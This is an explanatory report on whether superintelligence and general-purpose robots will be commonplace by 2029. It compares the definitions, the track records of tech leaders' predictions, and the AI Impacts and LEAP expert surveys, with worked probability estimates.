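# Whether superintelligence and robots will be commonplace by 2029

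## What would it mean for superintelligence and robots to be commonplace?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, from proving theorems to managing a company. No laboratory has shown such a system, but some technology leaders and forecasters expect one by about the end of the decade, along with robots in ordinary homes and workplaces. "By 2029" means by the end of that year, roughly three years from December 2026.

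The prediction bundles together four claims:

- A superintelligence exists. Some laboratory has a working system, whether or not outsiders can use it.
- The public can buy it. Ordinary people and firms can get access at a price that many of them can pay.
- Superintelligence is in ordinary use. A large share of people rely on it at work or in daily life.
- Capable robots are in ordinary use. Homes and workplaces have machines that do many kinds of physical work with nobody steering them.

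Before superintelligence can be in ordinary use, someone must build it and then release it. Each step depends on the one before, so it can be no more likely than that earlier step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence exists by 2029, a 50% chance that its maker releases it in time if it exists, and a 50% chance that it spreads in time if it is released. The chance of ordinary use by 2029 would then be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

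Laboratories already have systems that the public cannot buy. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. It came from an internal model stronger than the company's newly released GPT-6 Astra, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Cost can also keep a system in the laboratory. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that pace, a job that costs $1 billion today would take until 2032 to fall to about $250,000.

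Superintelligence and robots could each become commonplace without the other. A superintelligence could run entirely in data centres, and a robot could clear tables without being superintelligent. A superintelligence might speed up the design of robots, but someone would still have to build them.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the survey terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how much capability they require. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. Genewein and colleagues require much more, so a system could outperform every individual scientist and still not meet their definition. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts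 who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower milestone, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and its meaning has drifted since. Google DeepMind's widely cited Levels of AGI scale grades performance across most tasks. Its steps, as listed in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), are "competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead scores an AI from 0% to 100% on the kinds of mental tests that psychologists give to people, with a well-educated adult as the standard.

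In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their strength. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. So when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, his claim was hard to check. He gave no definition or test, as the AGI Society points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test.

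Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it includes physical abilities. The term at first covered physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field narrowed it as robotics fell behind computing, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Levels of AGI scale requires neither physical ability nor deployment in the real world. Metaculus, a forecasting site, still includes general robotic abilities in its AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, says this requirement makes the test too strict. The review also finds the test too lax in another way, since a system could pass without being able to do most remote office jobs.

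Surveys of researchers use two further terms, both from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines with no human help can do every task to a higher standard than people, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both milestones could be reached while nearly everyone still had a job.

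HLMI is harder to reach than superintelligence in that machines must do every task, including physical ones like plumbing, and do it cheaply, but easier in that they need only be slightly better than human workers. Respondents put full automation of labour nearly seventy years later than HLMI, although the two terms describe almost the same event, so a small change in wording can evidently move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, but one of their suggestions is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" and forget it when they hear "tasks".

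### One system, several verdicts

As of December 2026, the strongest models sold to the public include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Genewein and colleagues list feats by AI systems that include producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Control of robots is improving quickly from a low base. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that ranks robot-control software, reports a ninefold gain in three months on the firm's relative measure. But the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test that uses real robots.

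How such a system rates depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, appears to be better at mathematics than almost anyone alive. It scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI used it to put the fluid-flow proof into a form that a computer can check.

The results are different for office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their own research institute, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested the successors to the leading models, along with four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

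Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks for playing melodies on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But the models together moved a dish from a table into a dishwasher rack in five of 90 attempts, and none of them ended a laundry trial with any items in the washing machine.

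So one family of models is superhuman by a mathematics test and arguably AGI by a lenient definition, but it is neither HLMI nor superintelligence. The dishwasher task alone rules out HLMI, and the office tasks count against superintelligence, which concerns only cognitive work. Burnell and colleagues expect uneven profiles like this one and propose measuring ten mental faculties separately, from perception to social cognition, against a representative sample of adults. They add that even a full set of scores cannot replace testing the system in the job itself.

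### Which robots count

Millions of fixed industrial arms weld, lift and paint in factories, and most of them repeat a programmed path at one station. Robot vacuums navigate many millions of homes on their own, but they only clean floors. Driverless cars handle a far harder problem, since they must perceive and react to traffic, but they too do one job, and only where their operators run a service. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and its makers hope it will do many jobs in places designed for people. Humanoids are very scarce compared with vacuums or factory arms.

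Robots have been commonplace for years if the term includes robotic arms and vacuums, but not if it means machines that can tidy any house. A forecast about "robots" without further definition could refer to either kind.

An observer also can't tell much about who controls a robot from its shape. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a remote operator or a fixed script. A scripted robot replays stored movements, which works as long as every object is where the programmer expected it. A person elsewhere controls a remotely operated robot, watching through its cameras and moving its arms. A video of a humanoid folding a shirt could show any of these, but the type of control affects how widely robots can spread. If each robot needs an operator for most of its working day, a million robots need roughly a million operators, and their owners are still hiring people to do the work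 remotely.

*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) offers a five-level scale for robots, modelled on the levels of driving automation, that runs from single tasks to open-ended work. Robots partway up the scale can do many tasks but are not yet reliable at entirely new ones. They lack transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks outside their training. The coffee test, an old challenge that Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* links to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It mostly tests transfer, because brewing coffee is easy to automate in a kitchen that the engineers have measured.

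A general-purpose robot is an autonomous robot that does several unrelated physical jobs in places its makers did not prepare for it. This definition can include two arms on a wheeled base, but it excludes a humanoid that carries the same bins along the same route all day.

### How common is "commonplace"?

There is no natural point at which a technology becomes commonplace, so any threshold is a convention. One in ten is a reasonable choice because it is well beyond use by enthusiasts and pilot projects, but still far short of the near-universal use of refrigerators.

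| Claim | Yardstick |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists | Outside experts confirm that one system is far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work, long office projects included |
| The public can buy it | An ordinary person or firm can pay for access without special permission |
| Superintelligence is in ordinary use | At least one adult in ten uses it every week |
| Capable robots are in ordinary use at home | At least one household in ten has a general-purpose robot |
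| Capable robots are in ordinary use at work | At least one workplace in ten has a general-purpose robot |

The shares apply to a large, rich country, where expensive machines tend to spread first. The United States has roughly 130 million households and about eight million workplaces with employees, so the robot thresholds come to about 13 million machines in homes and at least 800,000 at work. Robots in one in a hundred American homes, or 1.3 million, would count as early adoption. Homes and workplaces need separate answers because a factory manager can rearrange a building around a machine and most families will not. A stricter reader could require robots in half of all households, which would push every date later.

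### How to read a forecast

Most forecasts are given as a median. One person's median is the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. A group's median is the middle answer, with half the members earlier and half later. Neither is a firm prediction. A good forecast gives the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates, which is more direct. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The headline "AGI in 2033" would match their median but leave out the one-in-four chance of AGI by 2029.

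The same goes for a median of 2035. In December 2026, the end of 2035 is nine years away and the end of 2029 is three. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, and the chance of no arrival over nine years is one half, then the chance of no arrival over three years is the cube root of one half, or about 0.79. That leaves a 21% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. A constant yearly chance may be too high for the early years. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of two, from the family of curves that AI Impacts fits to its survey answers, has a yearly chance that starts at zero and rises, and it gives about 11%. A forecaster with specific reasons to think three years is too short could go lower still, so it is worth asking forecasters directly for the probability by 2029.

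The way the question is asked also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents certain years and asked for the probability of HLMI by each. They gave the other half certain probabilities and asked for the year HLMI would reach each. The 50% point was 34 years away for the group given years and 17 years away for the group given probabilities. The published forecast, a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, gives the two groups equal weight.

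AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, then estimate the chance of machines becoming vastly better or vastly cheaper than humans at all professions. The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. Because these forecasts assume HLMI, estimating the chance by 2029 requires multiplying by the chance of HLMI itself. A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, multiplied by the 10% chance within the next two years, gives about 1% by 2029. This estimate is rough because it combines answers from different groups of respondents and leaves out cases where HLMI arrives after 2027 and the next step takes only months. Its inputs also date from October 2023.

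Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that someone will eventually build it. They give earlier dates than an unconditional forecast would give, because they exclude the possibility that nobody ever builds it.

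## Who predicts this by about 2029, and have their dates held?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have both predicted extremely capable AI and huge numbers of robots. Most other well-known forecasters of superintelligence give dates only for AI. One of Musk's main dates passed at the end of 2025, and several other predictions come due in 2026 and 2027, so these forecasters already have a partial track record.

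### Kurzweil's fixed date

The oldest prediction comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him $10,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each chat by text for two hours with the machine and two hours with each of three people, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human.

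Seeming human for two hours is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Kurzweil predicts a larger change for 2045, when he expects people to merge with machines and multiply their own intelligence. His 2029 prediction could therefore come true without superintelligence.

The date of his main prediction has not arrived, but the dates of many smaller ones have passed. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct, a generous score because he was grading himself. In his 1999 book he also predicted automated driving systems on most roads by 2019, which did not happen. Still, 2029 looked extreme when he chose it, and several heads of AI companies now expect human-level AI sooner.

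### Musk's moving dates

In 2017 Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything between about 2030 and 2040, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. By 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

In April 2024 Musk went much further, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025, and that in five years its total computing capacity would exceed that of all humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the first date, and an investor then proposed raising the stake, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not take the bet. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025, and a year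 later the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

According to Mehta, Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of that year. On 31 August he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* notes that this excludes physical work, such as manufacturing and manual labour. In September he wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science, so Musk may have meant only scientific fields. He did not explain what beating a field involves.

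These claims differ in wording, but all concern AI that outdoes the best people at mental work. Musk's predicted date was about 21 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away in August 2026, 28 months later.

Musk's forecast for AI that exceeds all of humanity has slipped as well. In April 2024 he forecast it for 2029. Later that year he was "100%" sure it would happen by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, or about 2031, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*.

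Musk's largest robot forecasts are for after 2029. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that the world would have at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, at $20,000 to $25,000 each. His nearer-term robot predictions have been no more accurate than his AI predictions. He said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla didn't start offering paid rides until 2025, with a small fleet in Austin, Texas. In April 2024 he said that Tesla might sell its Optimus humanoid to outside customers by the end of 2025, but it did not.

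By September 2026, Musk was talking about a billion humanoids and fivefold gains in productivity. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, asked Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, about the humanoid forecast. Brooks called it a "hallucination". He said that no humanoid now in service is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person, and that the figure is rising by less than 0.1 a year. If he means a tenth of one person's output, humanoids would need at least about ten years at that pace to match a human worker. Brooks has a stake in this too, because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

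### Altman's essay and his later statements

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that humanity is "close to building" superintelligence, but he gives no date for it. He does date earlier steps, including systems that can "figure out novel insights", which he thought would probably arrive in 2026. He was right about those, as OpenAI's models have since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the fluid-flow proof.

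He wrote that in 2027 the world may see "robots that can do tasks in the real world". Factory arms have done that for decades, so he presumably meant robots that can handle many tasks in ordinary places. He also imagined, without giving a date, that people would build the first million humanoids in the usual way and that those robots would then run mines, trucks and factories to make more.

In July 2026, Altman gave a later date for robots. According to the Chinese journalist 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said on a podcast that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment", when the general public takes them up, in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The comparison is optimistic, since anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT, but every robot has to be manufactured and delivered.

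Altman's best-known statement about 2030 is weaker than the headlines suggest. He told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things that people cannot. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, a reissue of a 2025 article) quotes the interview. Narrow software can already do things that people cannot. In the same interview, Altman said that AI making scientific discoveries beyond human reach would "start to feel like" superintelligence, and he thought this plausible within another couple of years. A system could make such discoveries and still fail at ordinary office work.

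Altman's statements in 2026 are bolder but even harder to check. In July he said that the singularity, a point at which AI advances too fast for people to predict or control, had more or less arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Five months later he described it as still to come, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). He also told TIME, in an interview Marcus quotes, that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen". That is hard to reconcile with his 2025 essay.

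### Amodei, Hassabis and Kokotajlo

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defines what he is predicting more carefully than Musk or Altman. He calls it "powerful AI" and repeats the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the best humans, and it works alone for days or weeks. Its maker can run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can operate existing robots.

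This is close to superintelligence, and a million such copies working together might meet Genewein and colleagues' much stricter definition. But Amodei's forecast does not require building more robots.

Amodei's dates have moved less than Musk's:

- In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*.
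- In January 2025 he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo reports.
- In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further.
- In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. These are the observed regularities by which models improve as their makers add computing power.

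The later end of his range has slipped by about six months, from the end of 2027 to mid-2028. The early end, 2026, is about to pass. Today's models meet part of his definition by proving unsolved theorems, but they do not yet match a capable employee. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because he adds that it could take much longer.

In March 2025 he made a narrower forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products. So he was roughly right about his own company, but wrong if he meant the whole software industry.

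Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been more cautious, forecasting that AGI, a lower milestone than superintelligence, would begin to emerge between 2030 and 2035. In May 2026 he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify a date. None of the dates he has given for AGI has passed yet.

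The earliest current date for superintelligence comes from outside the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, expects it in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil also expects AI to be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

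### How much weight the predictions deserve

The obvious reason to doubt these forecasts is that Musk and Altman have a financial interest in them. Musk became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June 2026, and OpenAI was preparing its own share sale when Altman announced the singularity. Marcus argues that Musk's errors nearly always favor his companies' share prices, and that Musk then moves the date without comment. When someone's errors all fall on the early side, it makes sense to treat the next date as early too, although a financial motive alone does not make a forecast wrong.

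Marcus has argued against optimistic AI forecasts for years, so he is hardly neutral. In early September 2026, he wrote that AI had solved approximately none of ten challenges he set in 2024. One challenge was to turn written proofs into a form a computer can check, and OpenAI's model did this for the fluid-flow proof later that month.

Financial interest also doesn't fully explain these forecasts. Kokotajlo has no AI model to sell, yet his date is among the earliest. Both Amodei and Altman have called for limits on their own industry. Amodei wants a slowdown that would allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Altman wants limits on how fast AI may improve itself, Sanders reports. Such warnings can double as advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful.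 If governments acted on them, superintelligence could arrive later than forecast even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

Company heads are worth listening to mainly because they see models before the public does. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had systems more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Outsiders have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo, and it did so in 2025.

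But early access to a laboratory's work helps more with forecasting the next release than with forecasting the world three years later. Amodei and Hassabis both see their own laboratories' unreleased work, yet their dates are years apart. Amodei and Altman have forecast near-term software fairly well, so 2027 or 2028 is worth taking seriously as an early date for something like powerful AI. Neither has had comparable success forecasting robots, and Musk's record on them is poor.

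| Predictor | Claim | When made | Target date | Robots included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | No |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 (missed) | No |
| Musk | AI beyond all humans combined | July 2026 | About 2031 (was 2029) | No |
| Musk | Superhuman at anything digital | August 2026 | End of 2027 | No, he excludes physical work |
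| Musk | AI beats all fields | September 2026 | End of 2027 or 2028 | Not stated |
| Musk | At least 10 billion humanoids | October 2024 | 2040 | Yes |
| Altman | AI that finds novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 (met) | No |
| Altman | Robots that do real-world tasks | June 2025 | 2027 | Yes |
| Altman | Models that do what people cannot | September 2025 | 2030 | No |
| Altman | "ChatGPT moment" for robots | July 2026 | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Yes |
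| Amodei | Powerful AI, if scaling laws hold | June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Only as equipment it can control |
| Hassabis | AGI begins to emerge | Before 2026 | 2030 to 2035 | No |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | November 2026 | 2027 | No |

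## What do surveys of AI experts say?

AI researchers who answer surveys generally give later dates than the heads of AI companies. In the largest survey, the combined forecast is roughly a 15% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2029 on one version of the question, and under 10% on another. The answers of a newer panel imply about a 2% chance by then of a kind of AGI that needs no physical skills. None of these surveys includes a direct question about the chance of superintelligence by 2029.

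### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, keeping most of the questions the same. It contacted people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues, using two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. In 2023, it had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. It offered each participant $50, after a pilot in which it offered payment to only half the people it contacted.

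| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Adding four venues to the survey does not explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from those venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier over the same periods, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

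Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, were steadier. The 2023 respondents expected machines to master them one year earlier on average than the 2022 respondents had. Compared with the 2016 respondents, though, they expected machines to master 15 of 18 tasks later, even though they expected HLMI 14 years earlier. These changes are hard to reconcile, since HLMI would require machines to master the individual tasks too.

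The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who answered could differ from those who did not. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author. Those checks don't rule out the possibility that people who are excited about AI are more willing to answer a survey about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this as a known weakness of expert surveys. It also points out the more basic problem that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to tell which experts are good at it.

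The survey is also old. Although a journal published it in October 2025, all its answers date from October 2023, before AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad or produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Katja Grace, its lead author, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). AI Impacts does not appear to have published those results.

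### The chance of human-level AI before 2030

AI Impacts' combined forecast from 2023 gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data that AI Impacts published. A straight line between those two points gives about 15% by the end of 2029. The forecast chance of full automation of labour does not reach 10% until 2037.

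Both curves are averages of many individual forecasts, and a minority with very early dates pulls them up. Half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed periods, the first being the ten years to 2033. Their median probability of HLMI by 2033 was 10%, but the mean was 18% because about one in seven gave it a chance of 50% or more. For full automation, the mean was 6% and the median was zero, meaning that at least half of those researchers saw no chance that machines could do every job by 2033.

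The 15% figure is an average across a large group of researchers who think HLMI before 2030 is very unlikely and a smaller group who think it could easily happen, so it does not describe a typical researcher. Averaging makes sense if nobody can tell which group is right, but it hides how much they disagree.

### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of two questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One group named the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, and the other gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. Their forecasts differed by 17 years at the 50% point. The wording also affected the early end of the forecast, which matters more for 2029. Researchers who named years gave a median of five years for a 10% chance of HLMI, which means 2028, while those who gave probabilities put the chance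 at 10% within ten years, which means 2033.

Researchers also gave earlier dates for single occupations when they were asked to name a year than when they were asked for probabilities. For example, those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 50% that machines would be able to replace shop assistants by 2043. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

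One possible reason is that people asked for a year tend to assume the event will happen and think about when, while people asked for a probability can easily answer zero. If so, asking for a year produces dates that are too early, but asking for a probability could produce dates that are too late, since people may answer zero for anything they find hard to imagine. The surveys don't show which wording comes closer to the truth.

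The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still, and the two questions differ in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who answered the HLMI question did neither. Their question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the full automation question did not.

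Thinking about the hardest jobs first probably makes people more cautious. That could improve their forecasts, because both milestones require machines to do everything, and the date depends on whatever takes longest. But it could also make them focus on one or two hard cases, such as surgery, and underestimate a technology that improves at everything together.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the earlier forecast, for HLMI, and one also gave the later forecast, for full automation. He recommends treating the two questions as different wordings of one question and giving them equal weight. His combined forecast, which uses the median researcher instead of the mean, is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. In this combined version, a quarter of respondents still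 gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The choice matters a lot for early dates, because the median almost completely hides the minority with very short timelines. The mean is therefore also useful for judging whether 2029 is possible, and not just what most researchers expect.

### From human level to far beyond it

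Researchers' views on what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed little between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, despite progress in AI. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%, while the estimate for within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%.

Only 282 people answered this question in 2023. The question counted machines that were vastly cheaper than human workers, even if they were no better. A machine that did every job about as well as a good human worker, at a thousandth of the cost, would qualify without being superintelligent. The chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI should therefore be somewhat lower than 10%.

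Another group of respondents judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and 24% gave it about an even chance. A third group put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, such as a tenfold one, at 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 80% within thirty.

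Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 depends on a fast transition from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to superintelligence. Most of the surveyed researchers think this transition could happen eventually but would probably take more than two years. If they are right, even HLMI in 2028 would probably not lead to superintelligence by the end of 2029.

### LEAP's forecasts for AGI

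The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in mid-2025 and plans to run it for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. About once a month, the panel answers a new set of questions, called a wave. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters, people who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

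This design has two advantages over the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP's average forecast changes because people change their minds, not because different people answer. Many of its questions are about the next year or two, so the institute can check which panellists forecast well.

The panel gave its AGI forecast in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, AGI here means an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

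- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This milestone is easier to reach than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and the machine can cost more than a person, but harder in that the system must be for sale and outperform nine in ten professionals. That level of ability is still well short of superintelligence.

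The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists. The experts' median date for this, if it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so their probabilities need to be multiplied by the 80% chance that it does. A 25% chance by 2039 then becomes 20%.

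This calculation is approximate because it multiplies two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel has three members. Ann gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Bob's answers are 80% and 10%, and Carol's are 95% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each member's own answers gives 10%, 8% and 57% for AGI by 2039, so the true median is 10%. With other numbers, the calculation could give too low a figure instead. The institute could avoid the error by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

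LEAP did not ask for a probability by 2029, but one can be estimated from the panel's dates. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of two fits all three dates to within a year and gives just under 3% by the end of 2029. Multiplying by 80% brings this to about 2%. A constant yearly chance of arrival doesn't fit the panel's dates. It would turn a 20% chance by the end of 2039, about thirteen and a half years after the wave closed, into about 6% by the end of 2029, about three and a half years after it closed.

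If the chance of AGI by 2029 is 2% to 6%, the chance of superintelligence by then would be even lower. But this estimate comes from the median expert, so like Adamczewski's forecast, it gives hardly any weight to the minority who expect AGI soon.

LEAP's experts also gave a later median date for AGI than AI Impacts' 2047 for HLMI, even though they were surveyed two and a half years later and their definition of AGI doesn't require physical work. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP's date could be later partly because most of the panel must agree that a system qualifies, which experts may argue about for years. Still, the difference is another reason to doubt that either date is precise.

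### Are LEAP's experts moving towards earlier dates?

LEAP first asked for an AGI date in Wave 8, so there is no earlier date to compare it with. But the institute repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

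Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Experts now give an 11% chance that AI will reach level 10 by 2040.

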